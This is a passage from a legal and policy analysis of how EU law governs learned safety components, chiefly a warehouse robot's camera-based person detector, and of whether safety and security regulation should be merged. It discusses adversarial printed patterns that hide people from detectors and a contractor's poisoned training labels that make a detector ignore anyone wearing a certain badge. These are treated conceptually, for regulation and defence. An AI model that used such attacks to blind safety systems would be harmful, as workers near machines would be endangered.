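None of these duties binds manufacturers of AI-enabled products yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

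If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could discourage repairs, because a manufacturer that retrains a weak detector might lose the exemption. The amending law does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change.

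The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider decides, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimization no longer qualifies. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, a condition that also appears in the European Parliament's summary of the text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. For example, software that plans efficient routes for a robot is exempt if a bad route only wastes time, but not if a bad route could send the robot into a walkway. Legislators left open whether "failure" includes a dangerous output that only an attacker could cause.

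The amendment's largest change was to move machinery from one of the AI Act's two groups of product laws to the other. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in the first group, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. For products in the second group, which now includes machinery as well as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only through the sector's own rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, records that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

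Article 15 therefore won't apply directly to a robot. Instead, the Commission must add new health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 15 and 73. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, robot manufacturers know roughly what they will contain but not their exact wording.

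### Is a fooled detector vulnerable?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", from industrial controllers to phone apps. It excludes type-approved cars, medical devices, certified aircraft, some marine equipment and products made solely for defence, but it does not exclude machinery. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the Act also doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses. However, if a product needs the manufacturer's own remote service to perform one of its functions, that service counts as part of the product, so a robot's detector is still covered if the manufacturer runs it in the cloud.

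From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also deal with new vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years, provide free security updates, run a coordinated disclosure policy and keep a software bill of materials. In *AI in every product*, the law firm CMS expects that manufacturers will in practice need a similar inventory for their models. That would go further than the American rule for medical devices.

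How much of this applies to learned components depends on the definition of a vulnerability. The Act defines it as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The Act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier EU law, and that definition includes any action that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people.

On a plain reading, an induced model error fits the definition, because the detector is susceptible to a certain pattern and a person who puts up that pattern takes an action that could harm others. The definition does not require a break-in, whereas UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as the protection of electronic components. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities" that manufacturers of high-risk systems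 should consider (European Union, 2024). Garberding (2026), in slides on how the Act applies to AI, also classes adversarial examples and data poisoning as AI vulnerabilities, but stresses that they "are not bugs".

There are two reasons for doubt. First, a preamble guides interpretation but is not binding, and this passage concerns what belongs in a risk assessment rather than what a manufacturer must repair or report. Second, if researchers can find a pattern that defeats any given learned detector, and every such pattern is a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell a learned detector. Under the Act, however, a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A pattern that works on a screen in a laboratory, but not on a moving robot, would not prevent a sale. The better reading is probably that induced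 model errors are vulnerabilities, but that the prohibition on selling covers only those an adversary could exploit in practice.

The duty to handle vulnerabilities is also flexible. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling*, a compliance website's summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, reports that manufacturers need not patch every vulnerability. Depending on the risk, a mitigation, a configuration change or advice to users may be enough. If a detector can be fooled, for example, the remedy could be a lower speed limit near people.

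The Commission has not yet settled how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. Its general guidance of July 2026 is not binding and uses 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts to explain topics such as scope, risk assessment and reporting, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026). The Commission is preparing separate guidance on how the two acts fit together. MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* lists definitions and overlapping security duties among the open points. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026) show that officials had drafted questions and answers by May and tentatively aimed to adopt them by the end of the year. The document does not appear to be out yet.

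A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements already counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The July amendment copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a manufacturer still has to show that its detector works in poor light. It also does not automatically help manufacturers of robots, because Article 15 no longer applies directly to robots. The Commission would have to write a similar rule into the machinery requirements.

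### Twenty-four hours to report

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

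Manufacturers submit reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users.

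According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only when reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it "in a system" whose owner had not agreed to this. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count. The Jeep hack of 2015 would not have triggered a report even if the Act covered cars, because the researchers weren't malicious and the driver had agreed to take part. American defect law has no such condition, so NHTSA can act before an attack.

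Reliable evidence is hard to obtain for learned components. A pattern taped to a shelf, like stickers on a road sign, may leave only a low score in the log, and a cleaner may throw the pattern away. Even a manufacturer that accepts that induced model errors are vulnerabilities may seldom have enough evidence to trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. One could also argue that a person who alters the shelf has not exploited anything "in a system". Whether such short deadlines suit learned components at all is a separate dispute.

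The reporting duty covers products sold before the Act applied, but not exploitation that manufacturers already knew about before 11 September. According to Sorena's summary of the Commission's position, if attackers exploit a flaw in a finished product, its manufacturer must report it even if the flaw came from a supplier's part. A robot company that buys its detector from a specialist therefore has to find out quickly about attacks on the detector.

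The number of reports received so far is not public. ENISA's answers, as updated on 15 October, contain no count, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that companies must type each notification into a form on the website, and that voluntary reports must wait for a later version. A manufacturer that learns of a working pattern from a researcher, with no sign of an attack, therefore cannot yet report it there, but it can contact its national CSIRT directly.

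### The Machinery Regulation and models that no longer learn

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and brings security into machine safety. Under the heading "protection against corruption", manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. A detector's stored parameters are safety-critical data, so altering them after installation should leave a record. The requirement applies less clearly to training pictures on a supplier's server, because they are not part of the machine.

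Under a separate requirement, control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, outside influences that include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" leading to a hazardous situation. This wording fits induced model errors better than anything in the vehicle rules, because it depends on whether the attempt is foreseeable and the result dangerous, not on whether the attacker touches the electronics. After years of published research on adversarial patterns, a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable, though it could still dispute whether they work on its machine.

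The Regulation also includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" on a short list of products that a notified body must assess. It does not define the phrase, and most learned components stop learning before they ship because their developers freeze the parameters after training.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen models count as self-evolving. In its view, the Regulation is aimed at hard-to-predict behaviour that emerged from training, and such behaviour is no easier to predict once training stops. A frozen network that recognizes hazards it has never seen before still differs from a conventional safety switch. The opposing argument is that, in ordinary language, a model with fixed parameters does not evolve, let alone by itself, and that legislators could have simply written "machine learning" if they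 had meant every trained component.

Intertek sells this kind of assessment, so it has a commercial interest in the wider reading, but its argument about purpose is still the stronger one for safety. A detector that never changes can miss a kneeling worker just as a continually learning one can. An attacker may even prefer the unchanging detector, because a pattern that fools it will keep working. But the argument about wording is hard to dismiss, and a court might prefer it.

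The answer affects both who does the assessment and whether the AI Act treats an embedded AI system as high-risk. Such a system is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and for many machines the entry on self-evolving behaviour is the only reason one would be required. If that entry doesn't cover frozen models, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the detector, and the AI requirements due in 2028 may not apply either, because the Commission's mandate is limited to high-risk systems. The rules on attacks and serious incidents might then not cover most of the learned safety components in European factories.

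### Consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps left by other product laws for goods that consumers buy or are likely to use. Where the nature of a product requires it, manufacturers and authorities assessing its safety must consider whether it has the cybersecurity features needed to protect it against outside influences, including malicious third parties, that could affect its safety. They must also consider any evolving, learning and predictive functions. Together, the two clauses could cover all four kinds of flaw in a home companion robot, for example.

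The Regulation sets no technical requirements for either, and it does not apply to risks covered by a more specific EU law. Manufacturers must immediately inform the authorities and warn consumers if they have reason to think their product is dangerous, and must report deaths and serious injuries without undue delay. The Regulation does not cover robots sold only to warehouse operators.

### Liability for a missing update

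The new Product Liability Directive lets people who suffer injury or certain kinds of property damage claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It does not tell manufacturers how to build products or whom to notify. EU countries must update their national laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products marketed after that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

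Under European Union product liability law, software, including AI systems, now clearly counts as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must take into account safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable for the whole injury, so a worker hurt when someone hacks a defective robot can claim against the manufacturer without finding the hacker.

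Manufacturers have traditionally been able to escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The law firm Freshfields notes that this defence is generally no longer available for certain defects that arise later, including those caused by software under the manufacturer's control or by a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that learns of an open port and never closes it can therefore be liable for an attack years after the sale.

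Liability for a missing update is harder to apply to a learned component. If no update can reliably stop adversarial patterns, a claimant may struggle to show that the lack of one caused the injury. The claimant could argue instead that the detector was defective from the start, because people near a robot are entitled to expect that a sheet of paper won't blind it. The manufacturer might reply that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that some countries may restrict. That defence seems weak here, because the general problem is well known even if the particular pattern is new.

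Claimants may find it easier to prove their case than before, because courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Without these rules, a worker would have little chance of explaining why a network with millions of parameters failed to detect a person.

### One warehouse robot

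Suppose that in September 2028 a German company starts selling a robot that carries pallets around warehouses across the EU. A learned detector uses camera images to find people and obstacles, and ordinary code stops the wheels when the detector finds one. The robot is connected to the warehouse network. The detector exists to prevent collisions, so it is a safety component even under the narrower definition. Assume that frozen models count as self-evolving, and that the Commission has by then copied the AI Act's incident deadlines into the machinery rules unchanged.

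In the table, "machinery authorities" are the market surveillance authorities for machines. "CSIRT and ENISA" refers to the series of reports due under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours, within 72 hours, and within 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

| Flaw | Safety and security laws that apply | Whom the company must tell, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Code flaw: an open port lets an intruder switch off the stopping function | Machinery Regulation; Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk; CSIRT and ENISA if an attacker has used the port |
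| Induced model error: someone hangs up a printed pattern that hides people from the detector | Machinery Regulation, with its new AI requirements; Cyber Resilience Act on the wider reading | Machinery authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk; CSIRT and ENISA if there is reliable evidence of an attack and the wider reading is right |
| Planted model flaw: a contractor mislabels training pictures so that the detector ignores anyone wearing a certain badge | Machinery Regulation, with its new AI requirements; Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk; CSIRT and ENISA if an attacker has exploited the flaw |
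| Unprovoked model error: the detector misses a worker kneeling in dim light | Machinery Regulation, with its new AI requirements | Machinery authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk |

If the detector's failure seriously injures someone, the company must also file a serious-incident report within 15 days, or within 10 if the person dies, regardless of which model flaw caused the failure. In all four cases, the injured worker can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

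Suppose the company discovers the mislabelled pictures before anyone has worn the badge near a robot. The contractor has maliciously planted the flaw but arguably has not yet exploited it "in a system". The company might still have to report a severe incident, because the contractor has corrupted a function that the product should protect. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to send the early warning.

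On the day of an accident, the company may not know which row of the table applies. If a robot hits a worker and the log shows a low detection score, the cause could be dim light or an attack using a pattern that someone has since removed. The company must tell the machinery authorities immediately if the robot presents a risk. It must tell the CSIRT within 24 hours of becoming aware of an attack, but it may become aware that same afternoon, three weeks later or never. The two reports go to different offices with different expertise, and the security team may never see an accident that the safety team has recorded as caused by bad lighting.

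The company would have fewer duties if it sold a robot today. The old Machinery Directive still governs the robot's design and has no comparable requirements on deliberate attacks. The company would have to report active exploitation under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Act's requirements for secure design don't apply for another year, and the AI requirements don't apply for another 20 months. If the company put the robot on the market before the new liability rules take effect next week, a worker injured in 2030 because the robot lacked an update would have to rely on the 1985 rules.

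## Merging safety and security regulation, or keeping them apart

Some engineers think the regulator responsible for preventing injuries from machines should also deal with the computer attacks that cause them, rather than leaving those attacks to a separate office. Others would keep safety and security as separate disciplines, each with its own standards and specialists, and specify what information the specialists must share. Both groups accept that an attack on a car's brakes can kill. They disagree about which authority should decide what the manufacturer must do, and about whether engineers can analyse accidents and attacks together. These are separate questions, because a single regulator can still require two separate analyses.

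### The case for industry regulators

Leverett and colleagues made a detailed case for merging safety and security regulation in their 2017 study. The European Commission wanted to know whether Europe would need one powerful cybersecurity regulator for all industries, security experts inside each industry's regulator, or a mixture. Leverett and colleagues concluded that most of the work belonged with the industry regulators.

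They start with the harms to be prevented, which differ by product. In transport, they argue, security is largely about safety, because the aim is to prevent crashes whoever or whatever causes them. For a fitness tracker the main concern may be privacy, while an electricity meter must not start fires, leak personal data, make theft easy or let a foreign power threaten to cut off the supply. A general cybersecurity office would have to learn the priorities of each industry.

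Industry regulators also know how people use a product. *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017), the full report of the study, gives the example of a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. A factory that connects typical industrial controllers to the internet without one is almost certainly negligent, but nobody can expect pacemaker patients to put firewalls around their implants. The factory owner can therefore be responsible for protecting the controllers, but responsibility for protecting the pacemaker has to fall on its manufacturer.

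Their other main argument is that manufacturers know far more about a defective product than buyers or regulators do, including its accident history, which often decides whether a claim or an investigation succeeds. In a memo to NHTSA in the 1970s, Ford argued that burn injuries and deaths from ruptured fuel tanks in its Pinto would cost society less than a recall. When the memo came out, public anger forced the agency to reopen the case, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. Information about security flaws is also withheld. Security testers often find a vulnerability in a client's equipment and suggest telling the manufacturer, but the client declines. A few weeks later, the testers find the same vulnerability at another company. This is a good argument for giving some authority strong powers to demand information, though a cybersecurity regulator could hold those powers just as well.

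Leverett and colleagues picture the resulting system as a grid. The rows are general rules on liability, transparency and privacy that apply to every product, and the columns are detailed safety rules for particular products such as cars, planes, medical devices and toys. General rules would require manufacturers to accept vulnerability reports and provide updates, while each industry's regulator would decide how secure an insulin pump or a braking system has to be.

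In 2017 the industry regulators had almost nobody with security expertise. The typical medical-device regulator in Europe employed no engineers at all, and one that could afford an engineer would sensibly hire a safety engineer first. The study therefore proposed a European Safety and Security Engineering Agency, or an expanded existing agency, to lend expertise to all of them, collect data on vulnerabilities and accidents across industries, and act as a counterweight to national security agencies. A shared agency would address an obvious objection to regulating by industry, which is that the same software may run in cars, pumps and lifts. But regulators would depend on borrowed experts for years, and an official who cannot judge a security argument may just accept the expert's view.

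### Pumps, meters and power stations

One of the study's main cases is the hackable Hospira infusion pump that the FDA told hospitals to stop using in 2015. Researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices, but the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many of them were vulnerable. Manufacturers said hospitals should block attacks at their firewalls, and hospitals said manufacturers should make the devices hackproof. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital, set its own security requirements, but few others could afford to. A regulator with authority over the product can end such a dispute by telling the manufacturer what to fix.

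Meanwhile, badly designed controls were killing patients. On one pump, the CME Bodyguard 545, the keys for raising and lowering the dose were 2 and 0 on some units, but 5 and 0 on others with the same model number. Leverett and colleagues estimated that usability failures in medical devices killed people in the low tens of thousands a year across the EU, about as many as died on the roads. No cyberattack had yet killed anyone in a hospital. Even so, the FDA appeared never to have recalled a pump because its controls were confusing.

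These priorities were backwards if judged by harm. But the FDA was already responsible for both problems, so the case is weaker evidence for merging safety and security regulation than it seems. A single regulator with authority over both hacked pumps and confusing keypads can weigh one against the other, but it may not do so.

A security agency took the lead on British smart meters. The government decided in 2009 to install meters that the power company could switch off remotely, aiming to reach 80 percent of homes by 2020. In 2010 two of the study's authors asked whether it made sense to give every home a remote off switch without making sure an enemy could not use it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, then became involved in redesigning the meters' security. Judging by presentations from its officials, the protections were mainly meant to stop a hostile state from bringing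 down the grid. The officials had paid little attention to customers who might steal electricity or power companies that might cheat customers, although the energy regulator, Ofgem, worried that fraud against customers could get worse.

Leverett and colleagues also mention Germany, where the federal information-security office published standards so strict that a meter could not have usefully communicated with a thermostat. In both countries the security specialists worked on the danger they knew best. But a national blackout would also injure people, and nothing in their account suggests that Ofgem had noticed the off switch before outsiders pointed it out. Britain needed the intelligence agency's expertise, but it also needed someone to keep the agency's concerns from crowding out everyone else's.

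A case from the American power grid is awkward for the study's own argument. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which regulates the grid's reliability, required cybersecurity controls at critical sites, including any power station capable of a "black start", which means starting up while the rest of the grid is down. Operators could not pass the cost on to customers, so some plant managers removed their black-start equipment to escape the rules. This made the grid harder to restart after any blackout, whether caused by an attacker or a storm. NERC made this mistake despite knowing the electricity industry well.

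### Adding attackers to the safety analysis

Merging can also mean changing how engineers analyse a product. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) use the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They start with an ordinary safety case and ask how the possibility of an attack would change it.

One of their examples is a device such as an infusion pump. The main claim in its safety case is that the pump does its job safely in use. Engineers divide this into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The claim about the present depends on several others: that staff know how to use the pump, that it is configured correctly, that the pump the hospital received is equivalent to the one evaluators tested, and that the tested pump was sound.

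The engineers then go through these claims with an attacker in mind. The hazards stay the same, since an overdose is equally dangerous whoever causes it, but their likelihood may change. Someone could have tampered with the pump between testing and delivery. The software tools engineers used to build or check it could have inserted malicious code or hidden a problem. The claim about the future must allow for attackers improving while the pump's defences age, which may shorten the pump's working life. Some claims are new, such as that the pump does not leak information useful to an attacker. The safety case must also specify which attackers it assumes.

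This method works well for finding gaps because it attaches each security problem to the safety claim it would undermine. It is less helpful for deciding how much security is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it will be hard to show that security risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British test for safety risks. The UK's National Protective Security Authority has nevertheless adopted the approach, and its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), a guide from a British working group, still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument, 12 years after Bloomfield and colleagues described theirs.

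In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) treat both accidents and attacks as failures of control. They criticize security analysts for concentrating on threats rather than on how a system gets into a state that a threat could exploit. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends one that Leveson developed for safety.

A team applying it to the warehouse robot would first list the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury to a worker. It would then draw a diagram of how the robot is controlled, showing that the detector reports people, the control code starts and stops the wheels, a supervisor sets the speed and the manufacturer sends updates. Next, the team would ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, omit it, mistime it, or end it too soon or too late. For example, it is dangerous if the control code doesn't order a stop when a worker is ahead.

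The team waits until this step to ask why this might happen. The corner may be dim, the lens may be dirty, someone may have hung up a printed pattern, or an intruder may have changed the detector's threshold. The safety and security versions of the method differ only here, where the security version adds deliberate causes. The engineers then look for a design that stops the robot whatever the cause, such as a laser scanner that can cut power to the wheels without input from the camera.

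This approach is attractive because a robot has a limited number of dangerous commands, whereas nobody can list everyone who might attack it. But the last step still requires someone who thinks like an attacker, because a safety engineer may add the scanner without noticing that the same maintenance password disables both the scanner and the camera.

### Separate standards with an interface

International standards bodies have mostly kept safety and security separate and written guidance on how to connect them. For industrial plants, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, explains how to use the IEC 61508 series on functional safety together with the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly.

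A central concept in the guidance is the "security environment". Security engineers protect the surroundings of a safety system, and safety engineers design the system on the assumption that this protection works. For example, a safety specification from the OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, covers only functional safety, and its compliance tests do not cover security. Whoever builds the final installation must provide a suitable security environment and analyse the threats to it.

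This lets a supplier certify a component without knowing about every factory that will use it. But if an intruder gets in, the safety system may have no defence, because its designers assumed that nobody would. Ladkin (2020) criticizes the guide on these lines in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, calling its notion of a security environment overly strong and its method of analysing security risks incomplete. IEC's later counterpart for factory machines, *Safety of machinery* (2023), addresses the problem more directly by identifying threats and vulnerabilities that could leave a control system unable to keep a machine safe, so that designers can take them into account.

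Carmakers use a similar pair of standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from a car's first design to its retirement, and engineers rate each threat by the damage it could do and how feasible the attack is. For physical injuries, the security standard takes its severity ratings from ISO 26262. Safety and security teams therefore have to agree on how bad a brake failure would be, though they judge its likelihood differently.

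Zhao describes Johnson and Kelly's more general version of this idea. They argue that safety and security teams are hard to combine because their procedures, information, language and professional philosophies differ. They propose that each team work largely independently and exchange specified information at agreed points. Zhao adds that a common vocabulary can hide problems. Reviewers who think of a tampered software update only as a "safety problem" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for evidence that the signature check works.

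Conversely, Leverett and colleagues had seen many safety experts dismiss security concerns as not their job, and they wanted standards bodies and test laboratories to stop calling security "out of scope". Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, part of an engineering handbook, describes completely disconnected work as inefficient but treats the choice between one combined analysis and two linked ones as less obvious. Two linked analyses seem workable if someone is responsible for checking for problems that both miss.

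### Attackers have no failure rate

One technical reason to keep safety and security regulation apart is that safety engineers often work with failure rates, which make no sense for attacks. IEC 61508 has four levels of rigour for safety functions, the second highest of which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of continuous operation. Engineers can support such a figure with test data on relays and sensors, but they cannot test how often somebody will decide to attack.

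The problem is worse when a product relies on several layers of protection. Suppose a robot has two stopping systems, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times that it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together only once in a million times:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

An attacker who finds a password that disables two safety barriers can make them fail together every time. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers in this way. Adding a guessed attack rate to a measured failure rate would give a misleading estimate of the risk.

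This is a strong reason to keep the calculations apart, but it does little to settle who should make the decision. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, points out that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. A machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still injure someone. Software doesn't wear out, and the fatal accidents with the Therac radiation machine depended on the precise timing of the operator's typing. A hospital physicist had to experiment persistently to reproduce them. Component failure rates would not have revealed that problem either, so safety regulators already have to accept other kinds of evidence.

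A design error still differs from an attack. Investigators could at least have estimated how often operators typed the dangerous sequence, but an attacker who knew the sequence would type it on purpose. A regulator therefore needs to know both how often a product fails in ordinary use and how hard it is to deliberately make it fail, and should not combine these into one number.

### Conflicts between the two goals

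A door lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds helps people escape, but an intruder can also open it by setting off the alarm. *Two sides of the same coin*, an article based on research inside a nuclear research centre, traces many everyday tensions between safety and security to three oppositions: enabling versus restricting movement, transparency versus confidentiality, and trust versus distrust.

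Supporters of separation can argue that safety and security each need their own advocate. A single team with a deadline might drop whichever requirement is harder to meet, and nobody outside the team would know. Supporters of merging can reply that two authorities may give a building's owner contradictory orders about the same door. Many doors avoid this conflict with a bar that opens them from the inside while they stay locked from the outside, but someone has to consider both requirements together to choose that design.

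Other conflicts have no neat solution. A pump that locks after several wrong passwords slows down an intruder, but also a nurse in an emergency. Separate teams should probably argue about how long the lock lasts, but someone has to make the final decision. The medical-device regulator is the natural choice because it can weigh both dangers to the patient.

Safety and security also have different customs for disclosing problems. Insurers use accident statistics to set premiums, local authorities use them to decide which roads to improve, and carmakers study crashed vehicles to design better ones. These efforts all work best when the facts are public. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, by contrast, depends on a period of secrecy. This seems to justify separate reporting channels, with accidents going to an open database and vulnerabilities to people who can keep them confidential.

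Leverett and colleagues accept the need for a delay but want it limited, with the information then available to everyone. They object to security agencies holding on to it, and they are suspicious of manufacturers that ask for secrecy. Volkswagen sued two universities to delay publication of a vulnerability in its remote keys, although thieves were already exploiting it. Secrecy in such a case probably benefits the company more than car owners. One regulator could follow both customs by reporting an accident at once and withholding the details of the attack for a fixed time. It would need staff who can tell which details are dangerous.

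### What learned components change

Separate safety and security regimes require problems to be sorted by cause, but the manufacturer of a machine-learning component may not know the cause. EU Cyber Direct's *No Safety Without Cybersecure AI* notes that interference is harder to confirm than a faulty setup, partly because other companies often label the training data or pre-train the model. This is a reason to have a single place to report accidents, where safety and security specialists both review each report.

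The idea of a protected security environment also works poorly for cameras. A factory can put its controllers behind a firewall and in a locked cabinet, but a carmaker cannot secure every road sign. A sticker that causes an induced model error reaches the detector through the lens, just as legitimate images do. Safety engineers who assume a secure environment would leave this attack out, and security engineers who guard the car's networks would find nothing wrong with those networks. The two teams could add altered signs to the topics they must discuss, but they would then have to study the same detector with the same images, which would remove most of the separation between their work.

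Separate safety and security regulators would also have to share responsibility for the remedy. Retraining a detector to cope with stickers on signs could make it worse at recognizing signs in snow, so someone has to approve the new version as a whole.

Products with learned components still need security specialists, however. According to guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems, the parts without machine learning are still open to attack. Someone who sends false data to the software that sets a vehicle's speed could make the vehicle hit an obstacle even though its sensors had detected it. Finding that weakness takes ordinary computer-security skills rather than the statistics needed to measure a detector's errors. Even for the detector, a safety engineer wants to know how many workers it misses in typical conditions, while a security engineer wants to know the worst result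 an attacker can produce, and a detector could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

On balance, learned components strengthen the case for merging responsibility and approval. They do not remove the reasons for separate testing.

### Which laws follow which model

The FDA now comes closest to what Leverett and colleagues recommended, because one agency can look at a device's separate safety and security analyses before it decides.

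US car law also merges safety and security regulation, since NHTSA handles both mechanical faults, such as worn parts, and security flaws, such as open ports. But no binding federal rule requires carmakers to produce a security analysis, so the agency does not regularly receive the evidence that supporters of separation want, even though it has the authority that supporters of merging want.

UN and Chinese vehicle rules keep cybersecurity separate from safety. Specialists examine a car's cybersecurity before it goes on sale, but no one may be responsible for some cases, such as graffiti on signs.

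The EU has used both models. The Machinery Regulation and Article 15 of the AI Act each cover both accidental errors and attacks. The Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act resemble the general rows of the study's grid and put several of the study's recommendations into law, including clearer liability for software and a duty to provide security updates. But the EU has not set up the engineering agency that was supposed to connect the rows to the columns, so an inspector investigating a robot accident may have to ask another office whether anyone has attacked the same model.

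## The case for handling model flaws as security vulnerabilities

Whichever authority regulates a product, its manufacturer needs a process for handling reported flaws. The software industry has developed one for code over about 30 years. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to write a fix, called a patch. The details then become public, with a reference number and a severity score, so that customers can check whether their version is affected and how urgently they need to update it. Some argue that regulators should extend this system to learned components instead of inventing another.

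The main argument is that a flaw's results matter more than its mechanism. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) illustrates this position with a command that leaks private data, which exploits a vulnerability whether its target is a database or a language model. By the same reasoning, anyone who can make a car ignore a stop sign has found a vulnerability, whether they do it through an open network port or with a printed pattern.

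The security profession's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to cover flaws in machine-learning models. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Changes in a system's surroundings can create a vulnerability. Buildings had no vulnerability to aeroplanes before aeroplanes existed, and machine-learning systems had none involving stickers on stop signs before there were self-driving cars.

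### From one notice to a shared reporting form

In March 2020 CERT/CC, the clearing house that had listed the Jeep's open port, published a notice about a whole class of learned components. It covered neural networks that sort inputs into categories and that developers train by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce errors. Suppose such a network *f*, with trained parameters θ, correctly gives an image *x* the label *y*. According to the notice, an attacker can find a second image *x′* such that:

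*f*(θ, *x*) = *y*, *f*(θ, *x′*) = *y′*, and the difference between *x* and *x′* is smaller than ε

Here ε is a limit on how much the attacker changes the image, and *y′* is a wrong label, which the attacker may be able to choose. Finding *x′* can take from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training networks on examples of attacks and surrounding them with other defences. It notified no manufacturers, because the notice described no particular product, and it left the severity fields blank.

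Spring and two others who wrote the notice then worked with Galyardt on a thought experiment about assigning such flaws CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers the industry uses for vulnerabilities in code. They found that the rules would allow it but that it would strain most of the surrounding practices. They made no firm recommendation, though they thought trying it would at least get academics who attack models talking to the people who run products.

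Later proposals differ over how much of the existing system to keep. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, wanted to apply existing disclosure policies to AI. Dempsey (2021) wrote in a summary, *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, that the policies should already cover AI models because they are software, but that many organizations won't realize this unless the policies mention AI. Dempsey and Grotto therefore recommended treating AI as covered and amending the policies to say so.

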